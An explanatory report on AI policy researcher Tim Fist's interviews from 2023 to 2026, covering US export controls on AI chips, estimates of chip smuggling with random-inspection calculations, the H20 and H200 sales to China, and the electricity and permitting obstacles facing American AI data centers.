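# Tim Fist's podcast interviews on AI chips, 2023 to 2026

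## Tim Fist, his interviews and the US rules on AI chips

Tim Fist is an AI policy researcher in Washington, D.C., where he directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. He works on compute, the computing power from specialized chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Since 2023 he has argued in print and on podcasts about who should get the most advanced chips and where in the world they should run. He first focused on chip smuggling and proposed random inspections to catch it. On podcasts in 2025, he spoke mostly about electricity for American data centers and less about how many chips China should be able to buy. By 2026 he was explaining how two countries that distrust each other might use chips to check that both were keeping an AI agreement.

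The background to these interviews is US export controls, the federal rules that require a license to send certain chips and chipmaking tools abroad, or forbid their export. Washington changed those rules several times while Fist was giving interviews about them, so the date of a remark matters. In the spring of 2025 he told McKenzie, in *The AI energy bottleneck, with Tim Fist*, that a sale of about 1.3 million Nvidia chips to China was "somewhat likely" to go through. By the time the transcript appeared, McKenzie had to add a note that the government had taken notice.

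### From engineering to policy

Fist was a senior machine learning engineer at Eliiza, an AI software company, and then head of strategy at Fathom Radiant, which develops AI hardware, according to *Tim Fist*, his IFP staff biography. *Timothy Fist*, his biography from the research training program MATS, lists governance as well as strategy as part of the Fathom Radiant job. He has also written software for farming, finance and telecommunications, and code that runs on an orbiting satellite.

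Fist says he turned to policy in 2022. He had worked in the AI industry for about five years, was living in Colorado, and had been wondering which technical problems to work on to help AI turn out well. Then the US government banned sales to China of all chips above a set performance level. Fist told McKenzie he was "blown away". He thought the ban was the most important thing that had ever happened in AI governance, because it changed which countries could build AI at all. He believes that who first builds an emerging technology, and where, strongly shapes what it becomes. On that view, a rule on hardware exports can matter more than a rule on how people use software.

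By 2023 Fist was a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense and foreign policy think tank, according to *Tim F*, a conference biography from the chip industry association SEMI. His reports for IFP begin in June 2024. He found that few people in Washington had his background, and that a medium level of industry expertise was enough to be useful there. He told McKenzie that the federal government had basically nobody working out what a new training technique would mean for policy a year later.

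Fist is also a doctoral candidate in engineering at Oxford, where he works on the security of AI chips, according to *Tim Fist*, a speaker biography from ITIF, another think tank. This research gives him close knowledge of the hardware behind his 2026 proposals and a professional interest in them.

### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of what a neural network requires. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs) for this, while Google and Amazon design their own chips. Fist told McKenzie that the chips make up about 80% of the total cost of an AI data center over a working life of five to six years. McKenzie added that this is very far from true of ordinary data centers.

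Training builds a model from data. Fist describes a large training run as pushing a data set of many trillions of words, or fragments of words, through hundreds of thousands of GPUs. A calculation with round numbers shows why one chip, or even a hundred, would be too few. If a run takes 10²⁵ operations and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, a single chip would need about 800 years, while ten thousand chips would need about a month if the work divides perfectly. By Fist's figure, the compute behind the most advanced models grows roughly fivefold each year, which compounds to 125-fold in three years. Better chips provide some of that increase, and larger clusters have to provide the rest.

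Inference means running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program. It often has a different bottleneck, memory speed. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND who has written with Fist, explained this in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* of August 2025 by reducing a chip to two numbers, how many operations it performs per second and how fast it moves data in and out of memory. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters from memory. If those parameters fill 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, the chip can read through them at most 40 times a second, however fast its arithmetic is. Operators partly get around this limit by serving many users in each pass, but the speed of inference still depends heavily on memory speed.

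The H20, an Nvidia chip designed for China to fall just below the 2023 US performance limits, is much slower than the H100 at arithmetic but has better memory. Heim put its arithmetic performance at about a seventh of that of the H100, the Nvidia chip that American labs were using in large numbers and that China could not legally buy. But the H20 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and hard to make, while the H100 has five. Fist told McKenzie that the H20 was about 20% better than the H100 at inference, chip for chip, which matches the difference in memory stacks. The advantage should hold only where memory limits speed. Processing a long prompt depends heavily on arithmetic, so the H20 is slow at it.

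Training and inference have also become harder to separate. Newer models reason at length before they answer, and developers use models to generate text for training the next ones. Both are inference, and both now help to make better models. For this reason, Heim thought the H20 had become more important after Nvidia designed it.

In Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Fist said that Nvidia designs about 90% of the world's AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of those, and around 70% end up with large US cloud companies. Because so few companies are involved, a US rule can cover most of the world's supply.

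### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first broad rules on October 7, 2022. According to *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023), the rules restricted chipmaking equipment, named specific factories, and barred Chinese buyers from AI chips above fixed performance thresholds. The chip ban also applied to foreign products made with American technology, software or equipment.

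Chip designers can work around fixed thresholds by making products that fall just below them. Nvidia slowed the connections between chips in its two best products and sold the results to China as the A800 and H800. BIS revised the thresholds in October 2023 to cover both. Nvidia then built the H20, which went on sale in early 2024. "You draw some lines, and then new chips get created right below those lines," Heim said. The revised rules limited arithmetic performance but not memory speed, so Nvidia gave the H20 the best memory it could get. The US banned the sale of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, but Chinese firms could still buy H20s with six stacks of it attached. Nvidia sold roughly a million H20s in China during 2024, according to TBPN Digest's *Tim Fist on the Nvidia-China H20 chip saga, Middle East AI deals* (2025).

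Officials in the Biden administration had wanted to act on the H20, Heim said, and ran out of time. The Trump administration stopped the sales in April 2025. It used "is-informed" letters, which tell a company directly that a product now needs a license and so avoid the slow process of writing a new rule. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and purchase commitments, a figure that AI Engineer, a conference organizer, takes from the company's results for the quarter. (TBPN Digest has $5.5 billion, which was Nvidia's own estimate in April.)

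The block lasted about three months. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration assured Nvidia in July 2025 that it could ship H20s again. The price, set in August, was 15% of the revenue, paid to the US government. President Trump said he had asked for 20% and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had talked him down. Trump called the H20 obsolete, but Heim disputed this, citing the chip's memory.

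On December 8, 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell approved customers in China the H200, a chip it had not weakened for the Chinese market. The H200 is from the same generation as the H100, one behind the newest at the time, and has more and faster memory. That morning a US attorney in Texas had announced the interception of $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, as host Jordan Schneider pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* on the decision. The day before Trump's announcement, IFP had published a report by Fist on whether to sell these chips.

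China then became the obstacle. BIS set out its licensing policy for the H200 in January 2026, and Beijing blocked imports of the chip. Allen discussed both that month in *The Future of Nvidia’s H200 in China*. BIS still licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), but the records label them "Approved, not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). BIS does not seem to have been slow to approve the sales. Three people told The Information, for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, that Kessler had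 pressed staff to approve them faster.

James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licenses in August. The United States reportedly allows each company 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. So as of December 2026, it is possible to get an American license for an H200, but China rarely gives permission to bring one into the mainland. Beijing has probably done more than Washington this year to keep the chip out of the mainland, although the House records cover approvals only through May.

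### The interviews

Fist's public case about chips is recorded in one article and five interviews, which are unevenly preserved. The 2023 argument comes from the article, which Fist wrote with Heim and Schneider and which first appeared in *Foreign Policy*. Schneider runs ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Because all three signed the article, we can't tell whose idea the inspections were.

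Two of the 2025 interviews followed *Compute in America*, IFP's series of reports on building AI data centers in the United States. Fist and his co-author Arnab Datta discussed the series with Kevin Frazier, a law professor, on a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier, Fist and colleagues (2025), in *Tim Fist and Arnab Datta on the Race to Build AI Infrastructure*). Fist and Datta then joined Schneider, along with Ben Della Rocca, who had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI infrastructure. ChinaTalk's *Energy* is the transcript of that episode, and CNAS's *Building Compute in America* (2025) gives its date as March 17.

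McKenzie and Fist must have recorded their interview between April 3 and April 15, 2025. McKenzie refers to *AI 2027*, a forecast that appeared on April 3, and Fist talks about the H20 sale as still pending, which it no longer was once Nvidia disclosed the block on April 15.

The conversation on TBPN, a daily technology talk show, is the weakest source of the group because it is known from a third party's summary. The wording is the summarizer's, and a number in it may have come from Fist or from one of the hosts. The 2026 interview has a transcript, but Fist was interviewed with Janet Egan of CNAS, who explained much of what current chips can already do.

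| Date | Where | Host | With Fist | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 11, 2023 | ChinaTalk newsletter | None (article) | Jordan Schneider and Lennart Heim, co-authors | Text of the article (Schneider and colleagues) |
| March 4, 2025 | Lawfare Daily | Kevin Frazier | Arnab Datta | Episode page (Frazier and colleagues) |
| March 17, 2025 | ChinaTalk podcast | Jordan Schneider | Arnab Datta, Ben Della Rocca | Transcript (ChinaTalk) |
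| April 2025 (recording) | Complex Systems | Patrick McKenzie | Nobody | Transcript with the host's notes (McKenzie) |
| May 16, 2025 | TBPN | John Coogan and Jordi Hays | Nobody | Third-party summary (TBPN Digest) |
| June 18, 2026 | Your Undivided Attention, episode 136 | Tristan Harris | Janet Egan | Transcript (Center for Humane Technology) |

The known podcast episodes about chip smuggling feature Fist's collaborators rather than Fist himself. Heim discussed it on ChinaTalk in early 2023. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, and his colleague Onni Aarne discussed it that October in The Dynamist's *Chip Wars, China, & Compute Governance w/ Onni Aarne & Erich Grunewald*. Fist and Grunewald's joint work on the subject is a CNAS report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). A month after it came out, Fist took part in a public discussion at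 ITIF on whether chips should have to report their location.

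## Keeping AI chips from China: smuggling, cloud access and the H20, 2023 to 2025

Fist's first public argument about chips was about enforcement. By mid-2023, the US ban on selling advanced AI chips to China was eight months old, and Chinese buyers had two ways around it. They could buy smuggled chips or legally rent time on chips in someone else's data center. Fist discussed both in *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023), an article with Heim and Schneider that first ran in Foreign Policy on June 21.

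### Random inspections

BIS relied mainly on screening buyers before a sale. Schneider and colleagues thought this was failing and wanted BIS to keep checking on chips after the sale. A buyer can set up a shell company in days, investigators may need years to expose it, and chips are small enough for smugglers to move thousands of them.

Manufacturers already give each chip a unique ID. Under the proposal, sellers would use that ID to register every sale of a controlled chip with BIS, and would also report secondhand sales and any chips lost or destroyed. BIS could never check millions of chips one by one, so it would pick registered chips at random for end-use checks, which are inspections to confirm that the registered owner still has the item. BIS already did such checks on large chipmaking machines.

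A sample is enough because the uses that worried the authors, such as training a large AI model, take thousands of chips running for weeks. They estimated that 5,000 inspections a year, costing less than $5 million, would give BIS more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling on that scale.

Fist and Grunewald worked out the logistics four months later in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). Every two weeks BIS would draw a set of IDs, and the owners would have to mail those chips to a nearby US trade office by a deadline too short for anyone to fetch a chip back from China first. Staff would check the ID, look for tampering and return the chip within a day or two. Inspections would take one chip in 2,000 out of working data centers each year, compared with the roughly 100 in 2,000 that Fist and Grunewald estimated fail each year anyway.

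The estimated cost had risen by then. They put a full program with 5,000 inspections at $11.8 million a year, including $9.9 million for 33 staff and $200 for each inspection. This was not quite the same program as the $5 million one, because it had room for 30,000 inspections a year. They thought a pilot would cost less than $1 million.

### What a sample can rule out

Suppose that K of the N chips on the register are missing and BIS checks n chips at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − K/N of landing on a chip that is where it should be. The chance that at least one check finds a missing chip is therefore

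1 − (1 − K/N)ⁿ

Fist and Grunewald used this formula in their CNAS paper, solved for n. With a million controlled chips abroad and 10,000 of them missing, 229 checks have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. BIS would have to do about 460 checks a year to have that chance within any six-month period. They rounded this up to checking one chip in 2,000 each year, or 5,000 checks a year once there are 10 million chips abroad.

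Fist was still using that ratio in 2026. He told Center for Humane Technology's podcast that the world has about 20 million AI chips, and that around 10,000 inspections a year would give 90% confidence that "they're all where they expect them to be". The formula does not support the word "all". A calculation that is not Fist's own, but uses the formula with his 2026 numbers, shows what 10,000 checks would catch:

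| Chips missing, out of 20 million | Chance that 10,000 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 4,600 | 90% |
| 10,000 | over 99% |

The 90% confidence therefore applies only when about 4,600 or more chips are missing. In six months BIS could make only half the checks, which raises that threshold to about 9,200. To be 90% confident of catching a single missing chip, inspectors would have to examine 18 million. This barely weakens the proposal, since a few hundred stray chips will not train a leading model, but the claim should specify the size of loss it covers.

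The calculation also assumes that every chip is registered, that inspectors select chips at random, and that they can tell a registered chip from a substitute. Checks cannot find a chip that was never registered, and Janet Egan said in the same 2026 interview that there is probably already a lot of untracked compute in the world. Fist and Grunewald relaxed some of these conditions when they suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer and checking trusted cloud companies less often. Owners also lose chips by accident, so a missing chip is a reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling.

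### How much smuggling there was

The 2023 article cited reports that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China. That October, Fist and Grunewald guessed that smugglers would bring in only hundreds during 2023, or perhaps the low thousands. Both figures could be right, because Chinese companies had time to stockpile chips legally before the ban. Fist and Grunewald saw a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if Chinese buyers made a concerted effort.

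Fist and Grunewald's 2025 CNAS report raised the estimate for 2024 to about 140,000 smuggled chips, more than ten times the earlier figure, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the middle estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year. Fist and Grunewald divided smuggling into two routes, estimated inputs such as the number of sellers and how many chips each sold, and ran simulations. Most of the inputs came from press reports. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but they called this data "patchy and likely unreliable".

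The 140,000 estimate is therefore an extrapolation from known cases, some of which are based on claims by people who sell smuggled chips. The authors write in one place that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000, which is too strong for a range that starts at 10,000. Elsewhere they say that at least 100,000 is more likely than not, which fits their model better.

The documented cases are large but total far fewer than 140,000 chips. The CNAS report describes an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, or $50,000 per chip including its share of the server. At that price, the $160 million Texas case of December 2025, which prosecutors called Operation Gatekeeper, would have involved about 3,200 chips. A $390 million case in Singapore would have involved about 7,800, if all the servers were bound for China. The three cases add up to about 13,000 chips over more than one year.

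C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched procurement and trade records for smuggled chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, between 2023 and 2025. (A diverted chip is one that was exported legally, then passed to a buyer or country not allowed to have it.) Together, these are probably a few hundred chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, which is reasonable because it could count only chips named in the records. It also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and whose owners may have ties to China. That figure is the company's total imports, not an estimate of smuggling.

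In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) said that recent news suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced US AI technology had reached China. That may well be right, but it doesn't provide a new count. There is good evidence that people smuggle chips by the thousand, but it is still unknown whether the total for 2024 was closer to 10,000 or 140,000.

With a chip register, random checks could have cheaply narrowed down how many chips were missing. If 140,000 of 10 million registered chips had gone missing, about 165 checks would have had a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only 10,000 were missing, the chance would have been 15%. BIS did about 1,000 end-use checks of all kinds in 2021, so it could have run a trial of this size.

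One case in the CNAS report also shows why the checks should be random and continue after delivery. The buyer of the 2,400 H100s kept them in a Malaysian data center for some weeks, in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them, and then sent them to China. A single visit soon after delivery would have found nothing wrong.

### Renting instead of buying

Inspections don't stop companies from renting chips through the cloud. In 2023 iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company that the US government had blacklisted over human rights abuses, was legally renting export-controlled Nvidia chips this way. Schneider and colleagues saw little practical difference between renting a chip and owning one, but they thought a blanket ban on Chinese customers would be a mistake.

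Their main reason was that Washington had no workable way to regulate foreign cloud services, so a ban would send customers to Chinese providers and the United States would lose its lead. Renting also leaves the chip with the provider, who can tell customers apart and cut off a dangerous one, whereas an exporter loses that control once the chip ships.

They proposed rules modeled on banking. Cloud companies would have to verify the identity of anyone using large quantities of controlled chips, with the strictest checks for customers who want thousands at once. A shell company that can fool an export licensing officer may also fool a cloud company, but the cloud company can end the service when it finds out. They also wanted Washington to restrict chip exports to Chinese cloud providers with data centers abroad if those providers refused to cooperate.

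In November 2026 BIS adopted a rule closer to this fallback than to the customer checks. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS filed the rule on November 16 and it took effect three days later. Anyone who exports or transfers controlled chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

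"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800 based on Nvidia's published speeds, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is well below the thousands of chips for which the 2023 article proposed the strictest checks. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for US-owned customers, because of the risk of diversion.

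According to BIS (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. It avoids the problem that the 2023 proposal identified with regulating foreign cloud services, because it regulates the chips those services need. But it sorts customers by where they are headquartered. A Chinese drug company and a Chinese military supplier therefore face the same threshold, while the 2023 proposal was meant to distinguish between them.

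### The H20, Huawei and the Gulf

Until April 2025, Chinese companies could also buy the H20 legally. Fist and his IFP colleagues had publicly opposed further large sales. According to TBPN Digest's summary of his May 2025 interview on TBPN, he gave much the same reason as Heim, that inference had become critical to developing frontier models.

He also argued that policymakers should look at how many chips China gets as well as how good they are. Huawei's chips might be slightly worse than Nvidia's, but enough of them would more than make up for the difference. He wanted Washington to limit both the chips China can buy abroad and the chips Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, can make at home.

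Figures in the 2025 CNAS report show how much quantity can matter. The best banned US chip was two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese one, but TSMC had reportedly made 2 to 3 million processors that ended up with Huawei. Huawei puts two of them in each Ascend 910C chip and loses about a quarter of the chips in assembly, which leaves 750,000 to 1.125 million. Each has a third to a half of the power of the best banned chip, so together they would equal 250,000 to 560,000 of those. This rough conversion ignores software, where Nvidia has a large advantage. Even so, the TSMC processors may have brought China more compute than all the chips smuggled in 2024.

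The same point weakens President Trump's defense of the H20 sales. In August 2025, in remarks quoted by ChinaTalk, Trump said Huawei already had a chip that did the same thing. If Huawei cannot make enough of those chips, a million more from Nvidia still add to China's supply.

People who favor selling chips worry that Huawei will otherwise flood the world with worse but cheaper chips and make other countries dependent on them. One of the hosts relayed this fear on an April episode of TBPN (2025), on which Fist was also a guest. By TBPN Digest's account, Fist agreed in May that countries without a competitive open-source option from the United States would turn to Huawei's hardware and the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. But he doubted that they would stay, because developers switch models whenever a better one appears. This is more convincing for models than for hardware, because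 a country that has filled a data center with Huawei chips can't replace them as quickly as a developer can switch models.

Fist cautiously supported the Trump administration's deals in the Gulf, which were meant to tie big early buyers to American technology. The United Arab Emirates would reportedly get 500,000 chips a year. About three-quarters would go to US companies building data centers there and a quarter to G42, a technology group backed by the country's sovereign wealth. Fist thought the safeguards were weak, since recipients could resell chips to China or rent them to Chinese customers.

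He also questioned whether G42 had cut its ties with China. The Commerce Department had required it to give up its Chinese AI holdings after a $1.5 billion deal with Microsoft, and G42 reportedly moved them to Lunate, a fund with the same ultimate owner. G42's quarter of the chips would be 125,000 a year, nearly as many as CNAS estimates were smuggled to China in total in 2024. The November 2026 rule now covers Fist's worry about the chips being rented out, but preventing resale still depends on somebody checking where they are.

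### Whether the controls work

All of this assumes that keeping chips from China slows its AI development. Some critics think the controls do more to speed up China's own industry. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes recent Chinese advances to better memory management and synthetic data rather than to the most advanced chips, and describes these workarounds as a rational market response to the controls. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argued on Grace Shao's podcast AI Proem that China can progress despite its shortage of compute. He is also skeptical of the idea of an AI race.

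The controls also reduce the revenue that American chip companies spend on research, as CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* points out. Foreign Policy's *The Cloud Can Solve America’s AI Problems* (2023) argues that the ban puts US companies' market position at risk because it covers every buyer in China, including those with harmless commercial uses.

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the State Department and on President Biden's National Security Council, disagrees in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He thinks Nvidia's Jensen Huang was badly wrong to say that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. He also thinks Huawei cannot catch Nvidia, and he sees signs that the controls are working.

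Critics of the export controls often cite DeepSeek, which trained very good models on limited hardware. Fist and Grunewald answered in their 2025 CNAS report that DeepSeek had used H800s, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023 and only 10 to 30 percent less powerful than the chips sold elsewhere. Its success is therefore weak evidence about the stricter limits that came later. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money was not the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Producing the synthetic data that Chatham House mentions also takes inference compute.

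The supporters have the better evidence on quantity. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, estimated that the April 2025 restriction on the H20 alone blocked about a million GPUs, according to AI Engineer. By CNAS's count, only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, which suggests that Chinese developers could not easily replace the chips they lost.

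It is harder to say how much the controls have helped Huawei. China's push for its own chips is much older than the ban. The hosts of TBPN said that Beijing named semiconductors a pillar industry in 1988, and that in 2015 it set a target of making 70% of its chips at home by 2025. The ban probably brought Huawei more customers, because Chinese AI companies had little reason to settle for its chips while they could buy Nvidia's best.

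## Power for American data centers: the interviews of 2025

In the spring of 2025, Fist talked more about where chips should go than about export controls. He told McKenzie that TSMC could not make enough AI chips to meet demand, so countries were competing for a limited supply. He wanted as many chips as possible to run in the United States, and he thought the main obstacle was electricity.

The argument comes from the *Compute in America* reports, which Fist wrote with Datta and Brian Potter. Datta, who directs infrastructure policy at IFP, did much of the talking about energy finance and law in the joint interviews.

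### The forecast

In the Lawfare episode by Frazier and colleagues, Fist forecast that a single training cluster, the networked chips that train one model, would need at least 1 gigawatt (GW) by 2027 and 5 GW by 2030. A very large nuclear plant produces about 1 GW. Fist repeated the forecast to McKenzie and compared it with xAI's Memphis site, which had about 200,000 GPUs and used about 400 megawatts. One gigawatt is 2.5 times that amount, and 5 GW is 12.5 times.

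He based the forecast on the fivefold yearly growth in training compute and on companies' announced plans, which were consistent with that trend. For example, Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a 5 GW supercomputer for as early as 2028.

Training a model with five times the compute can take less than five times the power. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute to train as GPT-3, but IFP calculates that its cluster was only six times as fast. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 for 95 days instead of 15 and ran the chips at 33% of their theoretical maximum instead of 20%.

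Developers can't repeat this for long. Perfect use of the chips would reduce the speed a cluster needs by a factor of 2.5 at most. Longer runs could reduce it by another factor of 4.4, but a developer whose run takes more than about 14 months would do better to start later with better chips. Together, these reductions come to a factor of 11, which fivefold annual growth would offset in 18 months. After that, developers need better chips or bigger clusters.

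Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that limits on the length of training runs might slow the growth of compute instead of leading companies to build larger clusters. The forecast therefore assumes that companies will keep paying for this growth.

The national figure is less reliable. According to IFP, AI data centers worldwide could need more than 130 GW of additional power by 2030, while US generation was on course to grow by only 30 GW. This compares global demand with American supply. The same report also puts demand growth at 60% to 330% of US generation growth, which works out to 18 to 99 GW, so 130 GW is best treated as a high-end figure.

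### Why idle chips cost more than electricity

IFP puts the cost of building a data center at about $45,000 per H100, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity costs about 5% of that, or roughly $560 a year. Doubling the price of power would therefore cost about as much as leaving the chip idle for 18 days. A company building a data center will therefore pay a lot for power that comes sooner and runs day and night.

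Fist told Frazier that electricity makes up about 10% of the total cost. Both this and his figure of about 80% for the chips are reasonable. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion (68%) going to computing hardware. Hardware's share of the yearly cost is higher because companies replace chips long before they replace buildings. If the hardware lasts five years, everything else lasts fifteen and power costs $80 per megawatt-hour, hardware comes to 79% of the yearly cost and electricity to 9%.

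### Power lines and lawsuits

Fist told McKenzie that the United States had built plenty of power plants in recent decades, but total generation had stayed flat because the new plants replaced retiring coal plants. Many of the new ones were wind and solar farms, which can't run a data center around the clock by themselves.

Transmitting the power was even harder. Fist said the country had added about 4,000 miles of transmission lines in 2013 and was now adding about 500 a year. (IFP's report dates the lower figure to about 2023.) A new line takes ten years on average, because it needs approval from every jurisdiction it crosses and the right to build on each piece of private land. A proposed line between Kansas and Indiana needed the consent of 1,700 landowners.

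Fist put much of the blame on lawsuits under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). NEPA requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them, whereas other environmental laws limit what a project may do to air, water or wildlife. NEPA is vague about how thorough the study must be. Opponents can sue over the study even after years of review, and then sue again. IFP calls this the "litigation doom loop".

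Fist's example was Cardinal-Hickory, a power line between Iowa and Wisconsin meant to connect about 160 clean energy projects. He told McKenzie that it "just keeps getting held up", but the line was already finished. Datta (2025) says in *Compute in America*, a talk with the same name as the series, that the regulatory process began in 2014, the approvals came in 2019 and 2020, and construction ended in 2024.

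The example still supports Fist's point about delay, but more than half of the ten years passed before the last approvals. Datta says agencies take so long because they are trying to make their reviews lawsuit-proof. Fist suggested a time limit on lawsuits, perhaps four years, after which a project could go ahead regardless. That would have done little directly to speed up Cardinal-Hickory, which was finished about four years after its last approvals. It would help mainly if agencies became less defensive.

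### Generating power on site

Fist proposed bypassing the grid with behind-the-meter power, electricity generated at a data center for its own use, without new transmission lines. This suits AI because training can happen almost anywhere. Once the training data is on site, the chips barely need an internet connection. If they do need one, fiber is easier to build than a power line because it can go around landowners who object.

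Inference usually has to be closer to users, who don't want to wait for replies. Fist thought this might change as people gave AI systems tasks that take hours, but he called it an open question.

Ben Della Rocca, the former White House official who joined Fist and Datta on ChinaTalk, thought it unrealistic, at least in the short term, to expect sites to generate 3 to 5 GW of their own power. A grid connection also provides backup and lets the owner sell surplus power. He preferred building short transmission lines, dozens of miles long, and thought the Energy Department had underused powers that could speed up their construction.

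The guests compared several ways to generate the power. The build times below are the minimums Frazier quoted from the IFP report, except the one for fusion, which is Fist's guess.

| Source | Time to build | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 3 years | Proven and runs constantly | Turbine shortage; about 20 years to pay off |
| Solar with batteries | No figure quoted | Costs are falling fast | Off the grid, needs a large surplus of storage |
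| Next-generation geothermal | 4 years | Runs constantly; can use oil and gas crews | Unproven at large scale |
| Small modular reactors | 6 years | Run constantly; factory-made parts | US lacks the workforce and fuel supply |
| Fusion | About 20 years | None in this period | No commercial reactor exists |

Fist wanted to pursue all of these, starting with gas and as much solar as possible. He was enthusiastic about solar's long-term prospects, but less so about using it to power off-grid data centers. When a solar farm on the grid stops at night, other plants take over, but an off-grid data center needs enough batteries to get through every night and every cloudy week.

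Datta and Fist were most excited about geothermal power. Engineers drill into hot rock, fracture it and pump cold water down one well. Hot water comes up through two others and drives a turbine. Datta told ChinaTalk that each set of three wells produces about 10 MW. Reaching 5 GW would take 500 sets, or 1,500 wells, and he said drillers in US shale regions had repeatedly drilled that many in a year.

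This shows that there are enough drilling crews, but not that the wells would work or that anyone would pay for them. Datta said one of the geothermal company Fervo's smaller plants was supplying Google with around 40 MW, but the figure in IFP's own report is 3.5 MW. Five gigawatts is about 1,400 times that. McKenzie, who advises a geothermal nonprofit, put the cost of a well at $20 million to $60 million, so 1,500 wells would cost $30 billion to $90 billion, not counting the power plants. Some wells would fail, and nobody knew how quickly the output of the others would decline. In the government forecast that Fist cited, geothermal would match the cost of gas in about 2032, two years after his deadline.

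Big tech companies mostly supported new energy sources by signing power purchase agreements, which are promises to buy electricity from a plant once it is running. Fist objected that these agreements don't pay for the first risky wells or reactors. IFP wanted the federal government to take on some of that risk through loans.

### The Biden order and the Defense Production Act

President Biden's executive order of January 2025, which Della Rocca helped write, offered companies Defense and Energy Department land for AI data centers. On ChinaTalk, Fist named two gaps in the order. It required clean energy, and although it allowed gas plants that capture their carbon, he said nobody could build those in time. Building on federal land lets a developer avoid many state and local permits, but it automatically triggers the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).

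Fist and Datta wanted to close the second gap with the Defense Production Act, which lets the president intervene in the economy to secure supplies for national defense. They justified this by arguing that the military would increasingly rely on AI models from private companies. One part of the act would let the president move data centers' orders for gas turbines and transformers to the front of the queue. Another provides loans and, in IFP's reading, a way to shorten environmental reviews.

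Moving one order up the queue makes some other buyer wait longer, because it doesn't produce another turbine. GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, was reportedly sold out past 2030. Schneider asked what would stop a president from giving all the turbines to a friend who was building data centers. Datta suggested that Congress add safeguards when it renewed the act.

Datta also said the plan was about streamlining procedure, not "getting out of environmental rules". The written proposal is more aggressive. Fist's short version, rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, suggests using the act to waive NEPA requirements for high-priority facilities and using secrecy protections to shield projects from legal challenges. People who worry about environmental review have good reason to object, since the public could lose both the environmental study and the chance to challenge a project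 in court.

Datta told Frazier that he expected courts to uphold the use of this authority. Della Rocca was more cautious, warning that if the government's legal case had any weakness, lawsuits could stop construction and add more time than the shortcut saved. He had a similar doubt about President Trump's repeal of the general NEPA regulations in early 2025, because the law itself still required agencies to review environmental effects.

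### Faster permits for stronger security

IFP wanted to use these powers in "special compute zones", regions where the government would help companies quickly build clusters of at least 5 GW. In return, the companies would have to protect their models from theft.

Fist saw a market failure in AI security. Training a model is very expensive, but a thief who copies its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, can run it fairly cheaply. Protecting the weights against Chinese state hackers is difficult and expensive, and Fist thought that any company forced to choose between excellent security and a six-month lead over its competitors would choose the lead. If fast permits and power went only to secure companies, security would help a company compete.

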